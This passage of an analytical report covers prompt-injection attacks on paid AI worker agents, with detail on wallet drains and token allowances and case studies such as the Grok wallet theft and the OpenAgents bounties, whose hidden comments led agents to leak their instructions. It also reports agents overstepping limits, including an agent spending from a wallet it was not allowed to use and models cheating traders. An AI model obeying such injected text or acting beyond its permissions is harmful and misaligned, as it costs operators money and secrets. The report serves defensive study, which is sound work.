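Reading the files is also risky, because each one could contain a prompt injection. For example, a comment could describe a strange setup file as a known workaround that needs no review. The model would then be judging the code partly on the word of the person who may have planted it.

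The payment terms also give the worker a reason to run the tests. If the tests fail, it doesn't get paid, and under ERC-8183 a rejection is final, so submitting an untested patch is risky. Even if the marketplace runs the official tests on its own machines, the worker will want to run them before submitting. It could write its own tests instead, but these would still have to run the requester's parser and load its dependencies. A worker that refuses to run any of the requester's code can do little more than submit an untested patch.

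### The same trick on human developers

Criminals were exploiting this incentive before agents took paid jobs. In the "Contagious Interview" campaign, under way since at least 2022, North Korean hackers pose as recruiters and approach software developers with attractive offers. After some friendly conversation, they ask the candidate to do a coding test that installs malware on the candidate's computer. Zorz (2026) adds in *North Korea's job interview scam runs both ways* that the hackers use pretexts such as technical difficulties to get candidates to run the code.

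The Hacker News' *Contagious Interview Campaign Compromises 30,000 Devices, Steals $10.71M in Crypto* (2026) reports the totals from a joint warning by agencies in Japan, the United States, Australia and Germany. The hackers compromised at least 30,000 devices in more than 100 countries and took funds or account credentials from over 7,000 cryptocurrency wallets. They stole at least $10.71 million, or about $1,500 per wallet. Zorz dates the infections to between December 2025 and July 2026. One victim in The Star's *How North Korean hackers are using fake job offers to steal cryptocurrency* (2025) went through a fake interview and noticed that evening that $1,000 was missing from the wallet on his computer. A wallet as small as the example worker's, which holds 500 USDC, may therefore still interest a thief.

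The campaign shows that skilled people run a stranger's code when a job depends on it, and that the code can often reach their wallets. Because it used malicious code against human victims, it isn't evidence of how easily a language model follows hidden instructions. The hackers had to invent companies and win each candidate's trust, but a worker agent on a market with instant start may take the job within minutes, without any conversation.

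### What the tests could read in the example job

If the worker runs the date parser's tests in its own environment, under the same account as the agent software, the test process may receive the code-hosting token automatically. Operators often store tokens in environment variables, named values that a program usually passes to every program it starts. If the token is in a settings file instead, the test process can open that file.

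The risk to the wallet depends on where the operator keeps the private key. If the key is in an environment variable or a readable file, the test process can copy it and send it to another machine. Whoever receives it can later sign a transfer of the 500 USDC from there. If a separate service holds the key, the tests can't read it, but they may be able to read the password the worker uses to request signatures from that service.

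Other things on the machine may be worth more than the wallet. The same account can probably read the API key billed for the worker's language model use, records of earlier jobs, and other requesters' code. The test process can also change files, including the agent's own instructions, which can affect later jobs. In Forever Security's case, the planted file made the agent rewrite its own configuration. A sandbox with no secrets and no network access would prevent most of this.

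Meanwhile, the tests can run normally and print their usual results. The worker sees them pass and submits a sound patch, and nothing unusual appears in the model's plan or its list of commands. If the requester is also the evaluator, as ERC-8183 allows, it can then reject the patch and take back the 40 USDC.

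## What can a misled worker reach?

A misled worker can reach everything its operator connected for the job, plus anything else its account on the machine can open. It can misuse a tool while the job is running, for example by sending a payment. It can also give away a credential, such as a token or private key, which an attacker can use from another machine after the job ends.

Agents sometimes use accounts nobody assigned to them, even without an attacker. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that in June 2026, an internal OpenAI model updating a crypto trading app needed to pay fees on a test network and paid them from a funded wallet it had no permission to use. The tokens had little real-world value.

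### What workers commonly hold

OpenClaw is an open-source program that runs an AI agent on the operator's own computer and can connect it to a shell, a browser and chat accounts. By default, it runs shell commands without asking for approval. The developers chose this default for a personal assistant with one trusted user, but an agent on a job market also receives messages from requesters the operator doesn't know. The developers warn that if several people can message an agent, each of them can steer all its tools.

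The same machine usually holds many secrets. OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* advises operators to assume that anything in the program's data folder may contain them. The folder can hold chat credentials, model API keys, tokens for outside services, and transcripts with private messages and command output. Operators can optionally replace plaintext credentials with references to a separate store, but OpenClaw notes that the agent can still read any plaintext copy left in a backup or an old settings file. One of OpenClaw's sample configurations connects the agent to GitHub with a personal access token, which carries whatever permissions the operator gave it.

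A misled worker with a browser can also reach every site where that browser is signed in. When a company's staff share an agent, OpenClaw recommends a dedicated browser profile with no personal accounts or password manager.

Virtuals Protocol's *acp-cli* is a set of instructions for the command-line tool that agents use on its marketplace. Each agent gets a wallet and can add an email inbox, single-use payment cards of $1 to $75, and an account that pays for its language model use. The inbox receives one-time codes, and the tool has a command to extract them. Workers need these codes to sign up for services, but a misled worker could give a stranger the code for an existing account. The tool can also set the cards' overall spending limit, so a misled worker might be able to raise the limit before spending.

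Credentials for the marketplace account are valuable too. ClawHub's *Virtuals Protocol ACP* audited an older skill (a package of instructions and scripts for an agent) and found an API key and a session token in a local file. Anyone who obtained the file might have been able to act as the worker, taking jobs in its name and delivering nothing. Virtuals lets requesters rate workers from 0 to 5 and sort search results by success rate, so the worker's reputation could suffer even after the stolen token stopped working.

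| What the worker holds | What a misled worker can do | What the operator can undo |
|---|---|---|
| Shell and files | Copy, change or delete whatever its account can open | Restore files from a backup, but not recall copies |
| Browser | Act on any site where it is signed in | End the sessions; some purchases and posts |
| Email and chat | Forward private messages, write to contacts, pass on one-time codes | Very little, once a message has gone out |
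| Code-hosting token | Copy private code or add harmful changes | Revoke the token and reverse changes, but not recall the code |
| Model API key | Run up a bill, or give others the key | Revoke the key, though the bill may stand |
| Marketplace account | Accept, abandon or subcontract jobs | Replace the credentials, but probably not delete bad ratings |
| Long-term memory | Save false facts or instructions for later jobs | Restore an earlier copy, if someone notices |
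| Wallet | Send money or let others withdraw it | Cancel future withdrawals, but not completed transfers |

*LivePI* (2026), a benchmark of prompt injection against agents, already tests some of these harms. One attacker goal is to make the agent forward a summary of recent inbox messages to an outside address. Another is to make it send a small cryptocurrency transfer requested in an urgent-sounding note.

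### How a worker can hold money

The simplest way to give a worker a wallet is to store its private key in a file or an environment variable. In its guide for connecting agents to wallets, Base tells users to keep the key in environment variables or a secure configuration file and never to type it in a message to the agent. This keeps the key out of the prompt, but the worker's shell and the requester's tests may still be able to read it. A misled model can send the whole balance. A thief who copies the key can also take whatever arrives later, and because an ordinary wallet's key can't be changed, the operator has to abandon the address.

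With a custodial payment API, a company holds the money and the worker has a credential for requesting payments. A misled model can request any payment the credential allows. Someone who steals the credential can do the same until someone cancels it, but the company may be able to stop a suspicious payment before sending it.

Virtuals uses an intermediate design. According to Virtuals Protocol's *EconomyOS integration guide*, each agent has a wallet that is provided by the company Privy and controlled by the agent's creator, and a separate key called a signer authorises its transactions. Privy says the setup command creates the signer on the operator's machine, asks for approval in a browser and stores the key in the operating system's protected keychain. This makes the signer harder to copy than a key in a text file, and the operator can revoke it without replacing the wallet. After that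 one approval, however, the agent can pay without asking again, so a misled model can request a payment without seeing the key.

Virtuals' default setting allows the wallet to send transactions only to Virtuals' own contracts. That should block a direct transfer to an attacker, but it may not stop the worker from hiring the attacker's agent. The worker could post a job, choose that agent, fund the escrow and approve the result, all through the marketplace's contracts. The setting also doesn't cover signed messages, since signing one doesn't send a transaction. USDC accepts certain signed messages as permission to move money, and someone else can submit them to the blockchain.

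A smart-contract account is a wallet whose spending rules are part of a program on the blockchain. Its owner can issue a session key with limited powers, such as paying up to 50 USDC to named addresses during one week. A misled model can spend only within those limits. A thief who steals the key has the same limits and can use it only until it expires or the owner cancels it. The skills.sh page *virtuals-protocol-acp*, for an OpenClaw skill, appears to describe this type of account. Its configuration includes a session key number and the private key of an approved wallet, again in environment variables. How much a thief could take depends on the limits attached to that session key.

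Under x402, a protocol for automatic web payments, a server answers a request with a price and payment instructions. The agent's software pays and sends the request again. If the software pays automatically, a misled model can spend money just by fetching a web address, without choosing a payment tool. A requester could put such an address in the job text as a source of test data. A stolen payment authorisation is of little use later because it is valid for only one recipient and one amount, but stealing the credentials behind it exposes the wallet, as in the other arrangements.

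In any arrangement that permits token allowances, a misled worker can grant one that an attacker uses later to withdraw tokens. A token such as USDC is a smart contract that records how much each address holds. Its "approve" function lets an owner authorize another address to withdraw up to a set amount at any time. Exchanges and escrow contracts use allowances to collect payments, so a request for an allowance can look like routine setup. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) lists approving, transferring and signing among the high-risk actions that prompt injection can trigger.

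Granting an allowance doesn't change the balance, so the example worker's wallet would still show 500 USDC when the job ended. The attacker could wait for more to arrive before withdrawing. Revoking a stolen signer or session key wouldn't cancel the allowance, because the token contract stores it separately. The operator would have to find the allowance and set it to zero.

### How injected text redirected transfers

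Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, gave an early demonstration that text from a stranger can move real money. They studied ElizaOS, an open-source framework for agents that trade cryptocurrency and use social media. Bots built with it managed over $25 million in total. They describe what an agent knows at time *t* as

*cₜ* = (*pₜ*, *dₜ*, *k*, *hₜ*)

where *p* is the user's prompt, *d* is outside data such as web pages and replies, *k* is fixed knowledge, and *h* is the stored history of earlier interactions. An attacker who can't write to *p* may still be able to write to *d* or *h*.

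In the first experiment, the researchers gave an ElizaOS bot an account on the social network X and a wallet on an Ethereum test network. Another account replied to the bot and asked it to transfer 0.001 ETH to an address the researchers controlled, and the bot did so. They repeated the request on the main Ethereum network, and the bot sent real money. ElizaOS kept the private key hidden from the model, but the model could still call the transfer tool.

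Marking outside text as untrusted data stopped this simple attack, except when the bot's owner had recently made a genuine transfer through another channel. The bot's history then contained a similar transaction, which apparently made the attacker's request look normal.

For the next attack, the researchers planted a false history in a bot's memory. They sent the bot a message on Discord, a chat service, with invented past exchanges in the middle and a harmless question about flowers at the end. The bot answered the question and saved the whole message. ElizaOS shared its memory across services and users, so when another user later asked the bot on X to make a transfer, the bot sent the money to the attacker's address, even though that user's request contained no injected text.

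Patlan and colleagues also redirected a test transfer by editing an agent's memory database directly, but an attacker would first have to break into the database. In their benchmark, planted memories succeeded more often than prompt injection on all four models they compared. The live demonstrations show that these routes worked on one framework in early 2025, but not how often a current worker would make the same mistake.

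In May 2026, an attacker used a similar weakness on a larger scale. Bankr, a service that makes crypto transactions in response to messages, had automatically created a wallet for Grok, xAI's chatbot. Bankr's founder said that Grok's X account controlled the wallet and that nobody at xAI administered it, according to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*. After the attacker posted a message in Morse code on X, Grok and Bankr transferred 3 billion DRB tokens, which OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) values at $150,000 to $200,000.

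CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* describes how public text served as authorization to spend from the wallet, so the attacker didn't need to steal a private key. A membership token had also expanded the wallet's transfer privileges. BeInCrypto reports that this token was a gift, so an outsider may have helped expand those privileges before using them. Bankr has since recovered about 80% of the funds, and the rest is in dispute.

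Attackers have also begun to leave such instructions where any agent might find them. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to push agents into making crypto payments. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents within ten days in the same month, one team by poisoning an agent's memory.

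Newer models resist much of this. *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) describes a small trial in October in which Claude Opus 5.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku each operated a wallet through ten tasks, six of which contained injected instructions. Neither model paid a false invoice or bought into a fake trading pool. Haiku reported trying to follow two other injections, but a safety filter blocked its tool calls. But both models proposed a deposit to a fake bridge, a service that supposedly moves tokens between blockchains. The bridge appeared in the documentation, where a worker on a coding job also expects to find legitimate instructions. The models knew they were on a test network, which may have changed how careful they were.

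### How the harm travels

A worker can pass the injected text to a second worker. Virtuals' instructions tell agents to hire a specialist for tasks such as code review, and to do the work themselves only if a search finds nobody. The tool sends the requirements to the new worker as the first message, so that message would include any injected text copied from the original job.

A misled subcontractor can also send text back to the agent that hired it through the work it delivers. On Virtuals, the hiring agent receives the deliverable in an event record and may judge it straight from there. Status messages are another route. *Bankr Agent* (2026), Gen Agent Trust Hub's automated audit of a Bankr skill, found that text from job updates reached an agent able to make trades, without filtering or markers to separate it from instructions. The audit did not demonstrate an attack.

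Mao and colleagues describe an experiment in which one compromised agent added instructions to its messages, and the agents that received them passed the instructions on. Nobody appears to have measured this kind of spread in a working job market, where agents differ in their models and software.

An evaluator that is a language model reads the same acceptance criteria as the worker. A dishonest requester could include text that persuades it to reject good work, so that the escrow returns the 40 USDC. A dishonest worker could put text in the deliverable to get bad work accepted. Mao and colleagues list four attacks on evaluators, including bribery and collusion with the worker. All four involve a corrupt evaluator, but prompt injection could also mislead an honest one.

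A worker's memory carries a requester's text into jobs for other requesters. A false note that a supplier has changed its payment address could sit in memory for weeks before the worker used it in a later task. OpenClaw keeps long-term memory as files in the agent's working folder and suggests backing up that folder in a private code repository. An operator can then restore a version from before the harmful job, if they can tell which job it was.

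### Which routes have direct evidence

Mao and colleagues organise these risks into 12 cross-layer attack vectors, in which a failure in one part of the system causes harm in another. They count a source as direct evidence if it contains a confirmed incident, a proof of concept or an experiment, and as derived evidence if it supplies only a related idea. The last two columns below give the number of sources of each kind.

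| Vector | What happens | Direct | Derived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-to-transaction | Injected text triggers a signed payment | 3 | 0 |
| Tool-to-reasoning | False data from a tool leads to a bad decision | 3 | 0 |
| Tool-to-transaction | A tool changes a payment after the model has decided on it | 3 | 1 |
| Supply-to-integrity | A plugin with a hidden backdoor alters transactions | 2 | 2 |
| Prompt-to-key | Injected text gets past the protection around keys | 1 | 3 |
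| Agent-to-market | Another agent exploits the model's biases in negotiation | 2 | 4 |
| Oracle-to-position | Small errors planted in a data feed add up to a loss | 2 | 2 |
| Identity-to-market | Fake identities build trust and manipulate a market | 1 | 0 |
| Collusion-to-escrow | Colluding evaluators drain the escrow | 2 | 4 |
| Negotiation-to-compliance | Agents split payments to avoid money-laundering checks | 1 | 3 |
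| Model-to-authorisation | A backdoor in the model defeats a spending check | 1 | 3 |
| Regulation-to-integrity | A gap in the rules enables laundering | 1 | 3 |

Every vector has at least one direct source, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The two direct sources for collusion-to-escrow, Virtuals' description of its own protocol and the ERC-8183 draft, are specifications, not reports of attacks. Mao and colleagues call collusion-to-escrow, model-to-authorisation and regulation-to-integrity more speculative, and consider the first four vectors in the table the most immediate risks.

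For the example job, prompt-to-transaction has the best support, because the ElizaOS experiments and the Bankr theft both ended in real transfers. Supply-to-integrity most closely matches harmful code in the parser's tests or dependencies, the route that Zhu and colleagues tested.

### The blast radius of the example job

The blast radius is the most damage that can result from misleading a worker. Suppose the example worker has no controls. Its private key is in an environment variable, its code-hosting token covers all the operator's repositories, and nothing limits its payments. Also assume that the requester is the evaluator.

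The attacker can take the 500 USDC, keep the repaired parser and reject the work, which returns the 40 USDC from escrow. This leaves the operator 540 USDC worse off than an honest job would have. The attacker has spent little more than network fees and can reuse the 40 USDC for the next job. Circle, which issues USDC, can freeze an address, but it is unlikely to act in time over 500 USDC, and a freeze would not return the money.

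The loss can grow if nobody notices, because an attacker with a copied key or a large enough allowance can also take later earnings. If the worker earned 40 USDC a day from honest requesters, a week's delay in noticing would cost another 280 USDC.

These amounts don't include losses from the other credentials. An attacker with a stolen model API key can run up charges to the account's limit, which might be far more than 500 USDC. With the code-hosting token, an attacker could expose private code or put a harmful change into software that other people install. Nobody could calculate the maximum for either loss from the job's price.

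Even the wallet alone makes the job a poor bet at a fairly low rate of attack. Let *p* be the share of jobs in which an attacker empties the wallet, and assume the operator refills it to 500 USDC each time. Ignoring running costs, the worker breaks even when

40(1 − *p*) = 500*p*

which gives *p* ≈ 7.4%, or about one job in 14. With only 40 USDC in the wallet, the break-even rate would be 50%, although the code-hosting token would be just as exposed.

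## How often do these attacks succeed in experiments?

Whether the example job is worth taking depends on how many jobs come from attackers and on how often an attack works. Let *h* be the share of hostile jobs. Let *s* be the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. If hostile requesters never pay, and a successful attack empties the wallet, the worker breaks even when

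40(1 − *h*) = 500*hs*

If every attack works, the worker can still tolerate at most 7.4% hostile jobs. That limit rises to about 14% if half of the attacks work, and to about 44% if one in ten works. Experiments can estimate only *s*, the share of attacks that work, and their results range from 0% to 100%.

Most experiments set in a marketplace test whether a seller's text can mislead a buyer's agent. In a job market, the worker sells its labour and the hostile text comes from the buyer. Researchers have tested attacks by buyers on sellers much less, and mainly with bug reports.

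### Sellers' text and buyers' agents

Louck (2026), in *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms*, compared eight models on a task in which a buyer's agent looks up a payment service on a marketplace, and the service's description contains a false rule about where to send the money. On CoralOS, one of the paper's three platforms, the description reaches the agent whichever model it runs, because the software doesn't verify marketplace content. Louck calls such flaws structural and lists 33 of them. Whether the agent then pays the attacker depends on the model, so that part of the attack is semantic.

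Louck presented the false rule as a compliance requirement, a technical override or an order from an authority. Louck tested each version on each model 20 times at each of three temperatures (settings for how random the output is). The 1,440 trials cost $0.72 in total. A trial counted as a success only if the model selected the attacker's wallet address for the payment, so quoting the address in a refusal did not count.

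| Model | Attack success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 98–100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 98–100% |
| Mistral Large | 99% | 97–100% |
| GPT-4o | 68% | 61–74% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 6–15% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% | 0–2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0–2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 0–2% |

Claude 3 Haiku is a small, old model and resisted every time, so size doesn't explain these results. Louck credits safety training, which is plausible, but the experiment compared finished models and did not vary their training.

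The models also resisted in different ways. Sonnet 4.6 identified the text as a prompt injection, while Gemini 2.5 Pro just didn't use the address. An operator reading the logs would learn about the attack only from Sonnet's.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents searched for restaurants or contractors, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, and paid. In the manipulation tests, a business put misleading text in its description, such as fake awards, invented reviews, warnings about competitors or a prompt injection. The stronger of the two injections was a fake emergency alert telling customers' agents to avoid the other businesses. The researchers measured how many of three possible payments the manipulative business received, averaged over five runs.

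The tactics had virtually no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually averaged less than one payment to the manipulative business, although the strong injection raised Gemini's average to 1.6 in the restaurant market. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B were much more vulnerable, and the injections often led them to send all their payments to the manipulative business. GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B also paid more to businesses with fake credentials and invented popularity. Qwen3-14B made few payments to anyone, so its low number of payments to the manipulative business isn't evidence of resistance.

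Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of these descriptions but failed nearly every time in Louck's test. The set-ups differ in many ways, so the reason isn't certain. One likely factor is that Louck's false rule looked like a normal part of making a payment, whereas the injections in *Magentic Marketplace* were instructions to abandon the comparison the agent was there to make. An operator can't assume that a model's attack success rate on one kind of job will apply to another.

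### Goals that resemble the task

For their shopping benchmark, Wang, Li and colleagues ran two browser agents, NanoBrowser and BrowserUse, in a working replica of an online shop, each with GPT-5 and with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Across 3,168 attacked runs, indirect injections in places such as product reviews succeeded between 41.7% and 68.6% of the time. Switching from GPT-5 to Gemini raised the success rate by 27 percentage points in NanoBrowser but by less than one point in BrowserUse, so the software around the model mattered as well.

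In one set of tests, attacks meant to make the agent buy a particular product succeeded in 71% of runs on BrowserUse and 79% on NanoBrowser when the product was in the category the user had asked for. The rates fell to 31% and 28% when the product was from another category. When the injected goal had nothing to do with buying, the rates were 6% and 28%.

If the same holds for coding jobs, a request for the machine's settings "to reproduce the fault" should work more often than a request to transfer 500 USDC, because asking for settings looks like part of repairing a date parser. An operator who tests a worker only with blatant demands for money would therefore probably underestimate the risk.

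Injections may succeed more often in job text than in product reviews. BrowserUse followed the injected text in 97.2% of runs when the researchers started it at that text, compared with 70.8% when it started at the shop's homepage. Wang, Li and colleagues attribute the difference to agents that failed before reaching the injection. A worker agent usually reads the job description at the start, so it has little chance to fail first.

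The researchers also put attacks in the user's own instructions, and the success rate rose to between 76.9% and 92.3%. These attacks used different templates, so their position may not be the only reason for the increase. Still, a worker that receives the job text as its task, as agents on Wuselverse do, is closer to this situation than to that of a shopper reading reviews.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, gave the attacker the more modest goal of getting a GPT-5 assistant to favour one seller's product. The seller could write only the product's accompanying text and knew nothing about the user. The text contained instructions to promote the product, connect it to whatever the assistant knew about the user, and offer help with the next steps. Six models played the users, who made the final decision.

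The average share of simulated users who approved the product rose from 9.5% to 86.9% in one test environment, from 15.9% to 62.8% in a second and from 27.0% to 60.6% in a third. Telling the assistant to connect the product to the user's needs raised approval by up to 36 percentage points more than just telling it to promote the product. The product always met the user's core requirements, so the experiment doesn't show that an assistant can sell people something useless. Real users might also be harder to persuade.

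The result matters for workers whose operators approve unusual payments by hand. A misled worker would write the approval request its operator reads, and could support it with true job details that the attacker never saw.

### Attacks on several agents

When a worker subcontracts part of a job, the attacker's text can reach more agents. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) tested attacks on a six-agent system that analysed financial documents. One agent coordinated the work, and the others had roles such as retrieving documents, running code and checking compliance. They tried 14 routes of attack with 50 texts for each, and counted an attack as successful when an agent acted outside its permitted role.

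Injections in tool results, such as retrieved documents, succeeded in 43% of attempts. The rate was 31% for messages between agents, 28% for attacks on the coordinator's handling of the work, and 19% for text in the user's own input. Poisoned documents were the most successful single route, at 48%.

These rates are high partly because Paul and Nandy give only the highest of three models' rates for each route. The models they tested, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, are all old by now. With 50 attempts per route, a rate of 36% also has a margin of error of about 13 points, so the smaller differences between routes may be due to chance. The six agents belonged to one system and trusted each other's messages by default. A subcontractor on a job market belongs to another operator and may run a different model, which could make an attack harder or easier to pass on.

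Attacks placed in the user's own input succeeded least often in Paul and Nandy's tests but most often in the shopping benchmark. Paul and Nandy think the low rate is partly due to their agents' standing instructions to reject unauthorised requests. Attacks in job text could have a high or low success rate, depending on whether the operator's software presents the text to the model as the task itself or as a stranger's document.

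### Orders from the agent's own side

*BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents respond to dishonest instructions from the party they serve. The experiment changed the agents' own prompts, so it measures obedience to an operator, not prompt injection by a counterparty.

The researchers built three markets for second-hand goods, each with 100 agents that traded for 30 simulated days. They then had the model under test run 20 of the agents in each market for another seven days. These agents received ordinary instructions, ordinary instructions plus sales targets and deadlines, or additional orders to exploit other traders, for example by selling things they didn't own. With five models, this made 45 runs.

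The table shows what share of the tested sellers' agreed deals went through on the platform even though the item was unavailable or in worse condition than the seller said.

| Model | Ordinary instructions | Orders to exploit others |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.1% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15.2% | 16.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 17.5% | 31.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19.7% | 41.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 55.5% |
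| All five | 15.4% | 33.4% |

A small increase doesn't necessarily mean that a model refused. When ordered to cheat, GPT-5.4 mini tried to list 22 items it didn't own, but it had done exactly the same under ordinary instructions.

Deadlines and sales targets, without any order to cheat, raised attempts to promise one item to several buyers from 71 to 107 across the five models. Job text normally contains deadlines too, so a requester could pressure a worker without writing anything a filter would recognise as an attack. But a requester's deadline might carry less weight than one in the agent's own prompt, and *BazaarBench* did not test this.

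The experiment is more informative about who might post hostile jobs. Some recent models will cheat other traders if their operator tells them to, and average simulated earnings rose from $20 to $33 per agent in the week when they cheated. A dishonest operator could therefore use such a model to run many fake requesters at once, which would increase *h*.

### From requester to worker

Agents that repair code from bug reports are in a similar position to the worker in the example job. *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk*, a 2025 paper on language-model program repair, describes a test in which SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent, received 51 malicious reports and proposed a patch for each. The researchers reviewed the patches manually and judged that 46 (90.2%) did what the attacker intended.

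In ten of the 46 cases, the patch could leak secrets or let an attacker run code in a poorly isolated test environment. Another ten patches added logic of the attacker's choosing, and 13 brought back a security flaw that the project had already fixed. The other 13 only wasted computing time or reviewers' effort. Without those 13, the success rate is about 65%.

*Red Teaming Program Repair Agents* (2025) presents SWExploit, a method for making the damage harder to notice. It keeps a bug report's description of a real bug and adds false technical details, so that the agent's patch fixes the bug but also opens a security hole. It then revises the report based on the patches the agent produces.

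*Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) tested a newer set of misleading reports, SWEADV, which succeeded in 48.5% to 54.0% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 18.8% to 26.4% for SWExploit. The agents also repaired the original bug less often, in 63.5% to 72.9% of cases instead of about 95%.

As in the shopping benchmark, success depended on how well the attacker's goal fitted the task. The agents were easier to steer towards weak hashing than towards path traversal. Weak hashing is an insecure way of turning data such as passwords into fixed-length codes, and path traversal is a flaw that exposes files outside the intended folder. Choosing a hashing function is a small part of a repair, and a poor choice can still pass every test.

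In these experiments, as in a job market, hostile text passes from whoever describes the task to the agent that does it. But the resulting bad patch harms the project and its users, whereas an attack on the example worker harms its operator. The requester in that example probably owns the date parser and has little reason to sabotage it. On a public bounty, however, a stranger may have written the issue, which makes the project a realistic target.

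The bug-report tests show that a task description can determine what a worker produces, but not how often one can reach its wallet. The poisoned-test experiment by Zhu and colleagues is closer to wallet theft because its goal was to steal a secret, but the attack was in the project's code, not the job description. *LivePI* includes the most similar goal, which is to use injected text to get the agent to find wallet files and seed phrases (the words that can restore a wallet) and email what it finds to an outsider.

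Little research examines job posts themselves. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) analyses 303 bounties from a live market where the workers are people. It lists a hijacked agent that posts malicious jobs as a theoretical threat, but its data contain no such case. *WeClawArena* (2026), a benchmark in which agents work for different users, includes attacks on both buyers' and sellers' agents through messages from the other side. In one setting, a shared software workspace, the attacker tries to obtain protected information about issues and code reviews.

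Researchers do not appear to have published any experiment in which they posted hostile jobs to independently run workers with a shell and a funded wallet. The closest estimates of *s* for the example job come from coding tests, and are roughly 20% to 65% for attacks with a security effect. Those attacks had other goals and were tested on particular agents, so the range is only a rough guide.

### Newer models and persistent attackers

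Most of these rates probably overstate how often the same texts would fool today's best models. *BazaarBench* used models as recent as GPT-5.5, but it didn't test injection. More recent evidence is scarce. In the October trial with test wallets, Claude Opus 5.5 fell for the fake bridge but not the false invoice. The trial was too small to give a reliable rate, but its result fits the pattern that plausible instructions work better than blatant ones.

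A rate of 0% also applies only to the texts the researchers tried. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs the text for the particular model or defence it will face. In an early case described by NIST, the US standards institute, an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known attacks much better than the old one. But the success rate rose sharply when the institute's AI centre developed new attacks specifically for the upgraded version.

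Public competitions bring in more attackers with more ideas. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes one with 41 scenarios, built with the UK AI Security Institute and several leading AI companies. To win, an attacker had to make the agent both do something harmful and conceal it in its final answer to the user. Each attack was a single text, whereas a requester can keep sending messages after seeing how the worker responds.

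A requester can also just try again. Louck's three zeros come from 180 trials each, which leaves room for a true success rate of up to about 2%. If every attempt had an independent 2% chance, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be

1 − 0.98ⁿ

which passes 50% at 35 attempts. Repeating an identical text may not give independent chances, because a model that rejected it once will often reject it again. But under ERC-8183 a requester who is also the evaluator can recover the 40 USDC after each failure, and can change the text before posting the next job.

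## What has been observed on live bounty boards and agent networks?

Only live markets can show how many jobs are hostile. A hostile post is evidence of an attempt, and an agent complies if it does what the post demands. Establishing a loss requires tracing a payment or a theft back to the text. Most of the live evidence so far concerns attempts.

### The OpenAgents bounties

In May 2026, a GitHub repository called OpenAgents began advertising bounties of roughly $2,000 to $9,000 for fixing bugs. The issues looked like ordinary coding jobs, such as repairing a rate limiter or replacing an insecure source of random numbers. But to have their work accepted, contributors to most of them also had to add a block to the code containing the full text of their startup instructions, along with details such as their operating system, home directory and working directory. The reason given in one issue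 was that this was necessary for traceability in automated checks.

A human contributor has no startup instructions, so the criterion made sense only for agents. The repository's contribution guide also treated the two groups differently. In a visible notice, whoever ran the repository wrote that humans were not allowed, that the bounties were symbolic and part of an academic study, and that nobody would merge the work. HTML comments before and after the notice described it as metadata and told automated systems to ignore it and carry on. GitHub doesn't display these comments, but an agent reading the raw file receives both the truth about the bounties and the instruction to ignore it.

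Several agents complied in their pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). One pasted its home directory and the opening of the instructions for OpenCode, a coding agent. Another included the start of Claude Code's instructions, the machine's operating system and working directory, and the address of a local network proxy. A third described itself as a "GitHub money-making digital employee" that scanned several repositories for bounties. One contributor later asked the maintainers to delete two pull requests because they contained prompts, a home directory path and apparently a wallet address. The contributor had already closed both, but the changes might still have been visible on GitHub.

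These leaks probably did little damage, since a wallet address is not a private key and the standard instructions of a popular coding agent are hardly secret. But operators also add their own text. *CONTRIBUTORS.json*, in a copy of the repository, has a field for platform instructions and three entries from mid-May. In one, the agent's goal is to earn $100 for a ChatGPT subscription, and it uses a GitHub token with full access to repositories. It isn't clear whether agents submitted these entries or the repository's owner invented them as examples. A genuine entry like this would help an attacker find workers whose tokens have broad access. If a system prompt contained a credential, as Wuselverse's once did, a worker that fully met the criterion would publish it.

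Nobody seems to have been paid. zk0x writes in *I Let an AI Agent Hunt Open Source Bounties for 48 Hours* that in late May the repository was about two weeks old and had 73 forks (copies made by other accounts) but no merged pull requests. This is a weak source because zk0x's agent also publishes articles, but the account fits the repository's own notice. Automated replies rejected pull requests and invited contributors to submit new ones within two hours. On 21 May, someone opened an issue warning agents that they would not be paid, and the repository's bot closed and locked it.

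Some agents became more careful. For example, one account that had pasted its instructions later submitted only its platform, software version and date. Either the model or its operator may have made that change.

No published study appears to have come out of OpenAgents, and the notice listed no researcher, university or ethics review. If it was research, its subjects included the operators, whose data became public. Most of them probably never saw the notice, because the hidden comments led their agents to skip it. A study that deceives people normally needs independent review and an explanation to participants afterwards, and there appears to be no public record of either. Without them, operators cannot tell whether the project was research or an attacker's attempt to collect information about agents.

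OpenAgents is the closest live match to the example job. The requester made its demand an acceptance criterion, and some agents seeking the bounty disclosed what it asked for. The compliance rate is unknown. The repository's numbering had passed 5,500 by late June, but GitHub numbers issues and pull requests together, and no count exists of the pull requests that contained instructions.

### Hidden attacks across GitHub

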